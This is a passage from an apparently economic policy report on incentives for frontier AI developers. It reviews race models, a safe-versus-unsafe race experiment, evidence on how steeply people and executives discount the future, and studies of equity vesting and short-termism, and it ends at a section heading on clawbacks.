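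### Rewards and punishments during the race

In most proposals for delayed payoffs, a government or donor pays. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead examines how developers could reward or penalize one another while the race is still on. The companies in its model tend to copy whichever competitors are doing well, rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the paper studies which behavior spreads.

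In each round of the model, a company either follows safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. The winner gets a large prize but may lose everything if it skipped precautions. That risk acts as a delayed penalty, and it has to be high to change behavior. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the companies as a group do better by being careful once the chance of losing everything exceeds 33 percent. But careful behavior spreads by itself only when the chance exceeds 78 percent, because a careful company shares the prize when it meets another careful one and gets nothing when it meets a reckless one. Between 33 and 78 percent, recklessness takes over even though it leaves the companies worse off.

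Han and colleagues then let careful companies intervene. A careful company can slow a reckless rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or it can speed up a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either intervention also slows the company that makes it, and takes effect in the next round.

Punishment can reduce recklessness even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver, and companies prefer to let others give them. But where the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, strong punishment suppresses fast development that benefits the companies, so the authors think rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown. This advice doesn't carry over easily to frontier AI, because the disaster in their model hurts only the company that took the risk. Counting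 the public's losses would strengthen the case for punishment.

Han and colleagues also report that their results hold if an inspector sometimes catches reckless companies and takes away everything they earned in that round. The final prize is so much larger than a round's earnings that losing them hardly matters. A developer racing toward AGI could just as easily ignore a fine based on this year's sales. To deter racing, a late penalty would have to take away a substantial part of the winnings.

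### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that companies respond to incentives in particular ways. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited players online, paired them and asked each to act for a company competing to develop a technology.

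In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they got 2 points each, and if both chose Safe, 1 point each. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

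The penalty came at the end of the race, when a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

The table shows how often players chose Unsafe from the second round on. It also gives the average points a player would earn by always choosing Unsafe, calculated from the rules.

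| Cap on setback risk | Unsafe choices | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 12 | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average, but a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn only about 5. With a cap of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe, but a player who expected a rival to always choose Unsafe would still do slightly better by doing the same. A single Unsafe choice was tempting even against a rival who always chose Safe, because in a nine-round race it would win the whole prize at a setback risk of only 10 percent.

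Fernández Domingos and Han announced in advance that they would compare the caps of 60 and 90 percent. They expected the higher cap to make players more careful but found no difference. They also measured each player's appetite for risk beforehand, using a choice among six gambles, and found that it did not predict Unsafe choices.

The evidence that a larger late penalty made people more careful is weak. Players chose Unsafe more often when the cap was only 10 percent, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between the caps were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

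The researchers then searched for other explanations using regressions that covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so on the previous move. In one of the main regressions, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

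The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant only in regressions that also included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association ran in the opposite direction. According to the paper, none of these patterns proves cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

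The researchers also built a model in which players follow one of four simple strategies. With a cap of 90 percent, the model's only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, while at 60 percent starting with Unsafe is an equilibrium. Human players did not differ in this way between the two caps, and the model fits their behavior only with a good deal of added randomness. Language models do not seem to be a good substitute for human players in this game. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), advanced language models follow extreme policies, while people vary more.

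The setback is the most useful part of the experiment for understanding delayed incentives, because it was a late and uncertain penalty. Players got the points and extra distance from an Unsafe choice immediately but learned only at the end whether they would lose everything because of it. The penalty also depended on their own conduct, as it would under a good liability rule. Raising its maximum probability from 60 to 90 percent still made no visible difference.

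But the whole session lasted about 20 minutes, so players had no reason to discount the penalty for delay. They could see their exact risk on the screen after every round, and they could be sure that the researchers would apply the penalty. A developer that might face a lawsuit in ten years knows neither the odds nor whether anyone will be able to collect. Unlike most liability, the penalty also didn't apply to a player who cut corners and lost the race. And the players were risking only a few pounds of their own, with no board, investors or public that their choices could harm. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a rival's behavior can matter more than the size of a late penalty, but it cannot show how well a penalty ten years away would deter developers.

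## How steeply do people and executives discount the future?

In the earlier example of a prize due in ten years with an even chance of payment, a developer that discounted at 5 percent a year would need a prize of $8.1 billion, and one that discounted at 30 percent would need $68.9 billion. Researchers have estimated discount rates from choices about snacks, tedious tasks, severance pay and executive bonuses, and their estimates cover that whole range. The estimates vary partly because people differ in patience, but they also depend on the formula researchers assume and on people's doubts about being paid, which can be hard to tell from impatience.

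### Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The calculations so far have used exponential discounting, in which a payoff loses the same share of its value in every year of waiting. A payoff due in t years has the weight

δ^t

where δ is the share of value left after one year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, δ is 1/1.15, or about 0.87.

Exponential discounters stick to their plans. They make the same choice between a payment in year five and one in year six whether they decide today or in year five, because only the one-year gap between the payments matters. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* that exponential discounting is the only formula with this property if the weight on a payoff depends only on how far away it is.

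In hyperbolic discounting, value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. The simplest version gives a payoff the weight

1 / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.25, the first year of waiting removes 20 percent of a payoff's value, but the eleventh year removes only 7 percent of what is left.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting, is easier to work with. An immediate payoff has a weight of 1, and any later payoff has the weight

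β × δ^t

where β measures present bias. If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is 0.7, anything that is not immediate loses 30 percent of its value at once, however short the wait.

To a person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95, $120 in a year is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × $120 = $79.80 today, so the person prefers $100 now. If both payments are delayed by five years, the $100 is worth $54.16 today and the $120 is worth $61.75, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. But in year five the $100 is available immediately, and the person takes it. A chief executive with similar preferences could sincerely promise in January to spend three months testing a model due in June, and then release it in June without the tests.

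### Paying for a commitment

People who foresee this reversal may want to make it impossible. In the example, the person would pay up to $7.58 today for a contract that delivered the $120 in year six and ruled out taking the $100.

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models a consumer who can hold savings in an asset that takes one period to sell, which keeps the consumer from spending the money on a sudden temptation. Laibson suggested that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making such assets easier to sell. By the same reasoning, equity that an employee cannot sell for years may protect the employee's own plans as well as the employer's interests.

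Some people choose to restrict access to their own money. Cohen and colleagues describe a study in which about a quarter of participants in the rural Philippines put savings in an account that restricted withdrawals, although it paid no more interest than an ordinary one. In an American experiment, participants put some money in a restricted account even when it paid 21 percent interest and an unrestricted one paid 22 percent. However, they were dividing $100 that the researchers had given them, and might have been more careful with their own money.

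Outside experiments, people rarely buy such commitments. Cohen and colleagues list three conditions under which someone might value one: the person must be at least partly aware of the problem, the commitment must be cheap, and the uncertainty that a contract cannot cover must be limited. The last condition is hard for an AI developer to meet. A developer that promises in January not to release a model before September may discover in July that the model its customers are using has a dangerous flaw that the new one would fix.

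### Money, snacks and tedious work

The best evidence of present bias comes from experiments that let people change their minds. Cohen and colleagues describe one in which Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week. Participants picked an unhealthy one 51 percent of the time. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, they picked an unhealthy one 83 percent of the time.

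People are more consistent about money than about tedious work. In a common experiment, participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, at several different interest rates. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from such experiments. The average was about 0.95. For money it was 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the statistical method, while for tedious work it was between 0.88 and 0.91. They also found signs that results showing weak present bias were somewhat less likely to be reported.

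*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Wang, 2025), a newer review of 86 studies, finds more present bias. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, again a large gap.

One reason to expect such a gap is that people do not have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone with savings or a credit card can take the offer with the better return and still buy dinner tonight, so the choice reflects interest rates more than patience. Cohen and colleagues report an experiment in which some participants chose an immediate check over a larger one two weeks later. More than half of them then waited over two weeks to cash it.

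Present bias in this narrow sense has little effect on how large a late prize must be. With Wang's estimate for money, a present-biased developer would need a prize only about 7 percent larger than an unbiased developer would, and even that assumes that the gain from racing is immediate. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which a delay of only a few hours greatly reduced present bias. Sales from a new model arrive over months and years, so β would reduce the value of the sales and the prize about equally.

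Other parts of the decision are more immediate. Testing takes work now, and the pleasure of announcing a breakthrough comes on launch day. Present bias could therefore lead a team to postpone a dull audit, or a founder to rush an announcement, even if neither is especially impatient about money.

### Soldiers and other people with real money at stake

Experiments usually involve small sums and delays of a few weeks or months. The sums were much larger in the early 1990s, when the US military offered people who agreed to leave a choice between yearly payments and a lump sum of about $25,000 to $50,000. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) studied the choices of more than 65,000 of these people.

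The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone who discounted at less than about 17 percent. For example, receiving $5,366 at the end of each year for ten years is worth the same as a $25,000 lump sum now at a discount rate of 17 percent, but about $37,700 at 7 percent. Yet about 90 percent of the enlisted personnel and half of the officers took the lump sum, according to Cohen and colleagues. Pleeter and Warner estimated that individual discount rates ranged from zero to over 30 percent and varied with education, age and other characteristics.

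Some people leaving the forces may also have refused the yearly payments because accepting them meant staying in a type of military reserve. Cohen and colleagues note that a later study of military retirement, by Simon, Warner and Pleeter, did not have this problem and found much lower discount rates.

Estimates from household decisions vary similarly widely. Cohen and colleagues report discount rates of about 5 percent from how Americans' spending changes with age, 11 percent from the jobs they accept at different risks of death, 15 percent from what they pay for fuel-efficient cars and 20 percent from their choices of air conditioner. Impatience explains only part of these rates, since a buyer may not think about next year's electricity bill.

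Studies that separate present bias from long-run patience can give a more hopeful picture. One study of household savings and debt in the review estimated β at 0.50 and δ at 0.96. People with those values care much less about a reward if they have to wait even a day for it, but each extra year of delay lowers its value by only about 4 percent. In the ten-year example, a developer with the same values would need a prize of $15.0 billion, compared with $20.2 billion for one that discounted at a steady 15 percent a year.

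Measuring a founder's patience would also be of limited use. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such measures almost always explain less than 5 percent of the differences in how people behave when trading off the present against the future.

### How executives value deferred pay

Senior managers resemble AI leaders more closely than soldiers or students do. *The Economic Psychology of Incentives* (Pepper and Gore, 2013) draws on a late-2011 survey of 756 executives in more than 17 countries about their pay. In one question, executives in the lowest pay group chose between a 75 percent chance of $37,500 tomorrow and a 75 percent chance of $90,000 in three years. Choosing the smaller sum implies a discount rate above 34 percent a year. Another question raised the sum available tomorrow to $56,250, so choosing it implies a rate above 17 percent. Better-paid executives saw the same questions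 with larger amounts.

From the two sets of answers, Pepper and Gore estimated a median discount rate of 33 percent a year. At that rate, a $100,000 bonus due in three years is worth about $42,500 today. Younger executives discounted more steeply than older ones, with a rate of 38 percent among the youngest and 28 percent among those aged 65 and over. Having a long-term incentive plan made no significant difference to the rate.

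The figure is rough. Only about 6 percent of the executives the survey firm invited took part, two-thirds of those participants earned $350,000 or less, and the choices were hypothetical. The questions separated executives at only two discount rates, so the researchers had to estimate some of the rates by extrapolating linearly well beyond those they had tested. The estimated national medians run from 14.6 percent in Germany to 69.7 percent in Mexico, although nobody in Mexico answered a question that tested a rate near 70 percent.

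Applying a three-year answer to a ten-year prize raises a further problem. The table extends the median executive's valuation of a payment in three years to ten years, using each of the three formulas. The last column gives the prize needed in the earlier example, with an even chance of payment.

| Type of discounting | Value today of $1 due in ten years | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 cents | $86.6 billion |
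| Quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 0.7 | 13 cents | $37.7 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 18 cents | $27.5 billion |

All three formulas fit the same answer about a three-year delay, but the largest prize they give is more than three times the smallest. Pepper and Gore's theory of motivation uses a hyperbolic formula. If people do discount hyperbolically, a steep discount over three years is a weaker objection to long delays than it seems.

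Executives also disliked risk. Many preferred a guaranteed $41,250 to a 50% chance of $90,000, although the gamble is worth $45,000 on average. They had a milder dislike of payoffs whose odds they could not calculate, such as company shares instead of a fixed bonus.

Pepper and Gore suggest that smaller awards without complex performance conditions might motivate executives better. But a delayed bonus rewards safety only if payment depends on how carefully the company acted. A bonus that pays out only if an inquiry in 2031 approves of the company's testing would be harder to value, and the executive may discount it further. The best condition would therefore be simple and depend on things the executive controls, such as whether the company completed the tests it had promised.

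Despite their steep discounting, executives in the survey rated long-term incentives as fairly effective, though the average score was only 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pepper and Gore's preferred explanation, which they present as a conjecture, is that boards make deferred awards larger to compensate for executives' discounting. If it is correct, deferred pay can still influence executives, but it is very expensive for shareholders.

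*The behavioural economics of executive incentives*, a later summary of research, also describes executives as steep discounters. It adds that they care more about how fair their pay seems compared with their peers' than about the amount. If an AI developer deferred its leaders' pay while rivals paid theirs immediately, its leaders might resent this more than the value lost to the delay alone would explain.

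### What companies require

Executives often decide with the company's money instead of their own, and the pressure to discount the future may then come from investors. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. Executives also said that share prices fell sharply when companies missed an earnings target.

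These executives were not necessarily impatient. A manager who cares about the company's value in ten years may still cut a useful project to meet a quarterly target if missing it would sink the share price. Deferring that manager's pay would do little to relieve this pressure. A publicly traded AI developer could face the same pressure, although investors in a young company may care more about growth than smooth profits.

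Companies also set their own discount rates, known as hurdle rates, which are the lowest returns they will accept on new projects. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected these rates from managers' calls with investors and analysts. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021. The average discount rate was 15.7 percent, while the average company thought that raising money cost it 8.4 percent. The software company Intuit said in 2014 that its capital cost about 9 to 9.5 percent and that it required a return of 15 percent.

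Much of the gap comes from how companies account for headquarters costs. Many leave some of these costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Among companies that Gormsen and Huber could be sure had counted all such costs, the average discount rate was 11.5 percent. That rate is probably the better one to use for a prize, which brings few headquarters costs. In the ten-year example, it implies a prize of $14.8 billion, compared with $21.5 billion at 15.7 percent.

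Hurdle rates also change slowly. When a company's cost of capital changes by one percentage point, its hurdle rate moves by only about a quarter of a point over three to four years. Gormsen and Huber find that the two move nearly together over periods longer than ten years, although a chart in NBER's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* shows hurdle rates moving only about 0.6 points per point after 12 years or more. Someone designing a prize could therefore treat a developer's hurdle rate as nearly fixed for the first few years, even if interest rates moved.

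The managers in these calls defended stable hurdles, arguing that a high hurdle keeps investment prudent and stops executives from expanding the company for the sake of expansion. Gormsen and Huber found that the gap between discount rates and the cost of capital had grown since 2002 at companies with more market power, but not much at companies with little. They also found that companies whose investments are hard to reverse raised their discount rates more when risk increased. AI developers that spend heavily on data centers may do the same.

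These figures describe companies and managers across many industries, so they don't show how patient AI founders and researchers are. This group could be more patient, because they are often rich enough to wait, or less patient, because they expect AI to change the world before a prize is due.

### When doubt looks like impatience

Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks that each year there is a 10 percent chance that the payer will go bankrupt or change its mind. That person would give a payment due in ten years a 35 percent chance of arriving. An observer who saw only the person's choices could not tell this doubt from ordinary exponential discounting.

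Uncertainty about the size of the risk can also look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a developer thinks a foundation is equally likely to be reliable, with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, or unreliable, with a 30 percent chance. The average chance that it fails in the first year is 15.5 percent. If it survives for ten years, it is almost certainly reliable, and its chance of failing in the eleventh year is only about 2 percent. The first year of waiting therefore reduces the expected value of a reward from the foundation by a far larger percentage than the eleventh does, as in hyperbolic discounting.

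In one case the match is exact. Let h be the unknown yearly rate of failure, and suppose that higher values of h are exponentially less likely and that their average is k. The chance that a promise survives for t years is then the average of e^(−ht) over all those possible rates, which works out to

1 / (1 + kt).

This is the simple hyperbolic formula again, although nobody in the example is impatient. Cohen and colleagues name Sozou and Halevy among the researchers who argue that delay is usually or always linked to risk. If only an immediate payment is certain, an extra preference for certainty could look like present bias.

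The two explanations predict different behavior later. A present-biased person plans to wait and then gives in when the smaller reward is close. A doubtful person who planned to wait for the later payment will still want to wait in year ten, if the foundation has survived and nothing else has changed. Only the present-biased person would benefit from a commitment.

Pepper and Gore believe that executives' high discount rates have mainly psychological causes. They argue that, under standard financial theory, the executives should have discounted at close to the risk-free interest rate (about 1 percent at the time), adjusted for local inflation. They found no significant link between national inflation and discount rates. They also gave the earlier and later payments the same 75 percent chance of being paid, so that nobody would be comparing a certain sum with a risky one.

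Whatever odds the question states, an executive could still reasonably trust a company's promise about the next three years less than its promise about tomorrow. People's answers also change with their circumstances. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of American households in the early 1970s, in which people demanded a smaller return for waiting after their finances improved. The average return they demanded rose by 35 percentage points during the study, and the researchers who ran it thought that inflation and limits on borrowing explained this better than a sudden loss of patience.

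The snack experiment is harder to explain as a sensible response to risk, since both choices were about the same snacks and people reversed their own earlier decisions. So people do have some present bias, but it is weak for money and cannot by itself produce an annual discount rate of 33 percent over three years. Even if we allow for present bias using Wang's β of 0.94, the executives would still be discounting at about 30 percent a year. The remaining explanations are strong long-run impatience, doubts about payment, or both.

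The reason for a high discount rate could greatly change the cost of a prize. Suppose that a developer's leaders discount at 33 percent but would discount at 8.4 percent, like the average company's investors, if they were sure of being paid. The difference is equivalent to a belief that the promise has about an 18 percent chance of failing each year. In the break-even example, the developer would need a prize of $43.3 billion if this doubt were counted in the discount rate instead of as a separate 50 percent chance. Putting the money in a trust that the leaders fully believed in would cut this to $5.6 billion. If the leaders were simply impatient, the trust would make no difference, and the funder would have to pay sooner or let them sell their claim after the tests. If they were present-biased, the funder should ask them to sign before the new model was ready and the temptation to release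 it was strongest.

Before promising billions, a funder could test whether a developer's leaders discount a delayed reward because they doubt it will be paid. It could ask how much they would accept today in place of $10 million due in five years, first if the money were only promised and then if it were already in a trust. A much higher answer for the trust would suggest that they doubt the promise. If both answers were low, a trust would be unlikely to help much, and an earlier payment would be the better choice.

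## Does slowly vesting equity lengthen managers' horizons?

A company can make even impatient managers look further ahead by making them wait to sell their shares. An executive who cannot sell any shares until 2031 loses money from anything that has hurt the share price by then. An impatient executive may care less about the price in 2031, but cannot sell at an earlier price instead. Economists have tested whether this works, mostly at American companies outside AI.

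### When a manager can sell

*Equity Vesting and Investment*, by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), explains why the total amount of equity a manager owns is a poor guide to short-termism. A manager's incentive to raise today's share price is

(shares owned) × (fraction the manager expects to sell soon) × (today's price).

Suppose a chief executive owns $10 million of shares, and cutting research would raise the price by 5 percent this year but leave it 8 percent lower afterwards. If the executive plans to sell $2 million of the shares this year, the cut earns $100,000 on those and loses $640,000 on the rest. If the executive plans to sell $8 million, the cut earns $400,000 and loses only $160,000. Doubling the number of shares would double all the figures without changing the decision.

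Vesting matters because managers tend to sell shares soon after they vest. They want to spread their risk, and they have to pay tax when the shares vest. Many companies also require executives to keep a minimum amount of vested stock, so newly vested shares let them sell more.

### Investment in the quarters when equity vests

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen looked at how much equity chief executives had due to vest in each quarter from 2006 to 2010, using 26,724 quarterly observations. They used vesting rather than sales because a chief executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment, without either causing the other.

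In quarters when the amount of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock, 16 percent above the average. Investment growth was lower by an annualized 0.2 percent of company assets, or 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. For the median company, that meant about $1.8 million less investment a year. Investment here means research and development (R&D) plus net capital spending on things like buildings and equipment.

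The design supports a causal reading because boards set most of the vesting dates years earlier, when they granted the equity. Business conditions in the quarter when the equity vested could not have influenced those dates. The researchers also compared each company with itself in other quarters, so lasting differences between companies do not explain the result.

The link between vesting and lower investment might not be causal. Boards might schedule vesting for times when they expect few good projects, but the link held for grants made at least two years earlier, and such forecasts are hard to make that far ahead. Cutting investment might also trigger vesting, because some shares vest only when earnings reach a target, but excluding those grants made little difference. The main analysis accounts for seasonal patterns that all companies share, but the link could still be misleading if a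 company's own spending always dips in the quarter when its shares vest.

Even if vesting does cause the cuts, they might be good ones. Edmans and colleagues could measure how much companies invested but not whether the investments were wise. They found no sign that the same managers were controlling other costs better, and some of the investment returned over the next three quarters, which suggests that managers had postponed useful projects. Optimistic earnings guidance raised share prices by about 2.5 percent, and chief executives sold an average of about $958,000 of stock in the 20 trading days after it, so their personal gain from the guidance was modest, at roughly $24,000.

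### An accounting rule that sped up vesting

A change in American accounting rules provides a cleaner test. FAS 123-R, adopted in 2004, required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had already granted. Companies could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. Early vesting cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78 percent.

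When a company had to comply depended on when its fiscal year ended. Companies whose year ended between June and December were much more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, and the others in 2006. Most had chosen their fiscal year long before, so the difference in timing was almost random. Ladika and Sautner checked whether each group cut investment in the year it was more likely to speed up vesting.

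The median company cut investment by $14 million. Its earnings then rose, its share price went up for a while, and over the next year chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the resulting shares. In a draft of the paper, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found no such pattern in the years before the rule, so a permanent difference between the two groups is an unlikely explanation. But the findings cover only companies that were willing to speed up vesting, and others might have reacted differently.

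According to the draft, the cuts occurred only in less competitive industries. A company with fierce rivals may quickly lose business if it stops investing, so its managers have less to gain from stopping. AI developers probably face such rivals, so their managers are unlikely to neglect research to please the stock market. The best evidence for slow vesting therefore concerns a problem that frontier AI developers may not have.

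### Buybacks, acquisitions and later returns

Share prices can be used to judge whether decisions made around vesting dates were good for the company. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) examined buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, and acquisitions of other companies, both of which can lift the share price when managers want to sell.

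A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5 percent, and the chance of announcing an acquisition by 0.2 points, from 5.7 percent. The same increase was associated with lower returns, by 0.44 percent a year in the first two years after a buyback and about 0.25 percent a year in the first two years after an acquisition. These effects are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if managers were acting for the short term.

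There is a serious objection to the buyback result. Companies usually stop buying their own shares, and stop insiders from trading, in the weeks before they announce earnings. They also tend to grant equity just after an announcement, and it vests on the anniversary. Buybacks and vesting therefore fall in the same months even if neither affects the other. Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, studied 2,377 companies and found that the link disappeared once they accounted for this schedule. Companies were less likely to buy back shares in months when the chief executive was selling. Share prices also did better than expected after these buybacks.

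The buyback finding now looks weak because Dittmann and colleagues directly tested the rival explanation, the corporate calendar. They didn't test acquisitions or investment. The calendar is a less obvious explanation for the investment cuts, since trading bans don't stop a company from building a factory.

### How long executives wait

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012), in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, measured pay duration, which is the average vesting period of everything an executive receives in a year, weighted by value. Salary and bonus count as zero years. Someone who gets $2 million in salary and bonus and $2 million in shares that vest in three years has a pay duration of 1.5 years.

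Stock and option grants mostly took three to five years to vest, yet the average pay duration was only 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for executives overall. Companies with shorter pay durations used more accounting adjustments that move future earnings into the present. That fits short-termism, but boards choose pay to suit the company. A risky business might have both volatile accounts and short vesting periods, and statistical corrections cannot fully rule this out. The published version, *Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2014), reports that pay duration is longer at companies with more R&D and growth opportunities.

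The 2012 draft also gives a reason shareholders don't insist on long vesting periods everywhere. In its model, a manager who is paid only in the distant future picks long-term projects but avoids risks that shareholders would like to take. The public might welcome that caution at an AI developer.

### Shareholder votes for long-term pay

Evidence from shareholder votes suggests that long-term pay can have the opposite effect on risk. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines 808 shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay from 1997 to 2012. Companies where such a proposal won 50.1 percent of the vote should differ little from companies where it won 49.9 percent, so any sudden difference at the threshold is probably due to the proposal passing.

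On the day of the vote, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14 percent better than shares in companies that narrowly rejected one. Two to four years later, the companies that passed one had yearly operating profits that were higher by about 0.9 percent of assets. Their R&D spending rose by about 0.4 percent of assets, roughly a tenth of the average. More of their patents were either very widely cited or hardly cited at all, and more explored fields that were new to the company. Managers with longer horizons seem to have taken bigger risks, although their companies' share prices did not become significantly more volatile.

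Only 65 of the votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold, so the estimates depend on few close cases. Boards could ignore the results, though long-term pay did rise after proposals passed. Shareholders mostly target large companies, so the findings may not apply to a young developer controlled by its founder.

### Care for people outside the company

These studies mainly measure whether managers look after their own company's value, but a few look at how employees and outsiders are treated. Flammer and Bansal found that ratings of how companies treated employees and the environment improved after shareholders approved long-term pay. Fu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon to Sustainability*, found a similar link at 1,144 companies between 1998 and 2018, using ratings that also cover communities, human rights and product safety.

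Fu and colleagues think that managers with long horizons use good conduct as insurance for the company's reputation. The link grew stronger in mining, oil and similar industries after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which put other companies' reputations at risk. It was also stronger at companies likely to face lawsuits or data breaches. If this explanation is right, slow vesting encourages managers to prevent harm that would also hurt the company, but gives them no added reason to prevent other harm. The researchers concede that they may not have fully established cause and effect.

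The form of the equity also matters, because stock options reward taking risks. An option's holder gains when the share price rises above a set level, but loses nothing more however far the price falls below it. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* summarizes a study of 1,916 American companies in which a one-standard-deviation increase in this incentive was associated with 6.7 percent more workplace violations, including breaches of safety rules. A developer that wanted careful leaders would therefore do better to pay them in slowly vesting shares than in slowly vesting options.

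### Would a longer horizon slow an AI race?

In most industries, R&D and capital spending are signs that managers are thinking ahead. At a frontier developer, this spending pays for researchers, training and data centers, which the developer also uses to race. If the findings on investment carried over, slower vesting would increase this spending. Some of the extra money might go to safety research, but we can't tell how much from any of the studies.

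A longer horizon could also make winning more attractive. If the leader in AI keeps most of the market for decades, a chief executive who must hold shares for ten years has more reason to care about taking the lead than one who can sell next month and so cares mainly about the price then.

How much slow vesting adds to the temptation to race depends on what investors can see. If they already expect a lead to bring enormous profits, the share price rises as soon as the company pulls ahead, so managers who can sell early also gain and slow vesting adds little. It adds more when investors underestimate the lead, for example because the company keeps its best model secret. But investors may also fail to notice that a company skipped its safety tests. In that case, slow vesting prevents managers from profiting from a launch by selling their shares before the danger shows.

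Long-dated equity discourages recklessness only if there is a large enough risk of a catastrophe or government shutdown that would make it worthless. In the earlier example, skipping three months of tests raised the expected value of an engineer's shares from $1.8 million to $2.2 million. The engineer would gain from the tests only if skipping them created more than about an 18 percent chance that the shares became worthless. The people who would suffer the catastrophe would surely want the tests at a much lower risk.

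The reply is strongest when regulators would close only the company at fault, because a company can then protect the value of its shares by being careful. It is weaker if a rival's accident would bring down the whole industry anyway. It fails if the harm falls on outsiders and never costs the company much.

It also fails if insiders can sell before the price falls. Edmans and colleagues describe how Bazaarvoice, a software company, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price climbed above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, and the price later fell below $7, at which the stock they sold would have been worth less than $32 million. A long enough ban on selling after the deal would have left the insiders with that loss. But if a lawsuit over an AI accident took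 ten years to reach a verdict, managers whose stock vested over four years could sell it before then.

Long vesting can even encourage short-termism if the board might replace the chief executive before the options vest. Laux (2011) shows this in a model in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*. An executive who would forfeit unvested equity if dismissed has more reason to look successful now. If an AI developer's board would dismiss a leader who let a rival get ahead, a large unvested grant would make that leader more eager to race.

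Letting equity keep vesting after an executive leaves would remove this fear. In 2019 the US Council of Institutional Investors recommended schedules that might begin vesting after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive had left by then. The drawback is that such equity no longer gives executives a reason to stay. Ladika and Sautner report that, in the accounting-rule episode, significantly more chief executives left voluntarily after their options vested early.

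Shareholders may not want longer vesting either. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) found support for a theory that when optimists set the share price, current shareholders can gain from pay that rewards short-term results, because they can sell to those optimists. If optimists set the price of AI shares, boards may need outside pressure to lengthen vesting. In Britain, a 2018 revision of the Corporate Governance Code raised the minimum vesting period for executives' equity from three years to five.

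## Do bonus deferral and clawbacks reduce risk-taking?

Slow vesting makes executives wait for their pay, but an executive who behaved recklessly usually still receives it. Malus and clawback provisions let the company take that pay away, and regulators already require versions of them at European banks and at companies listed in the United States.

### The American rule on clawbacks

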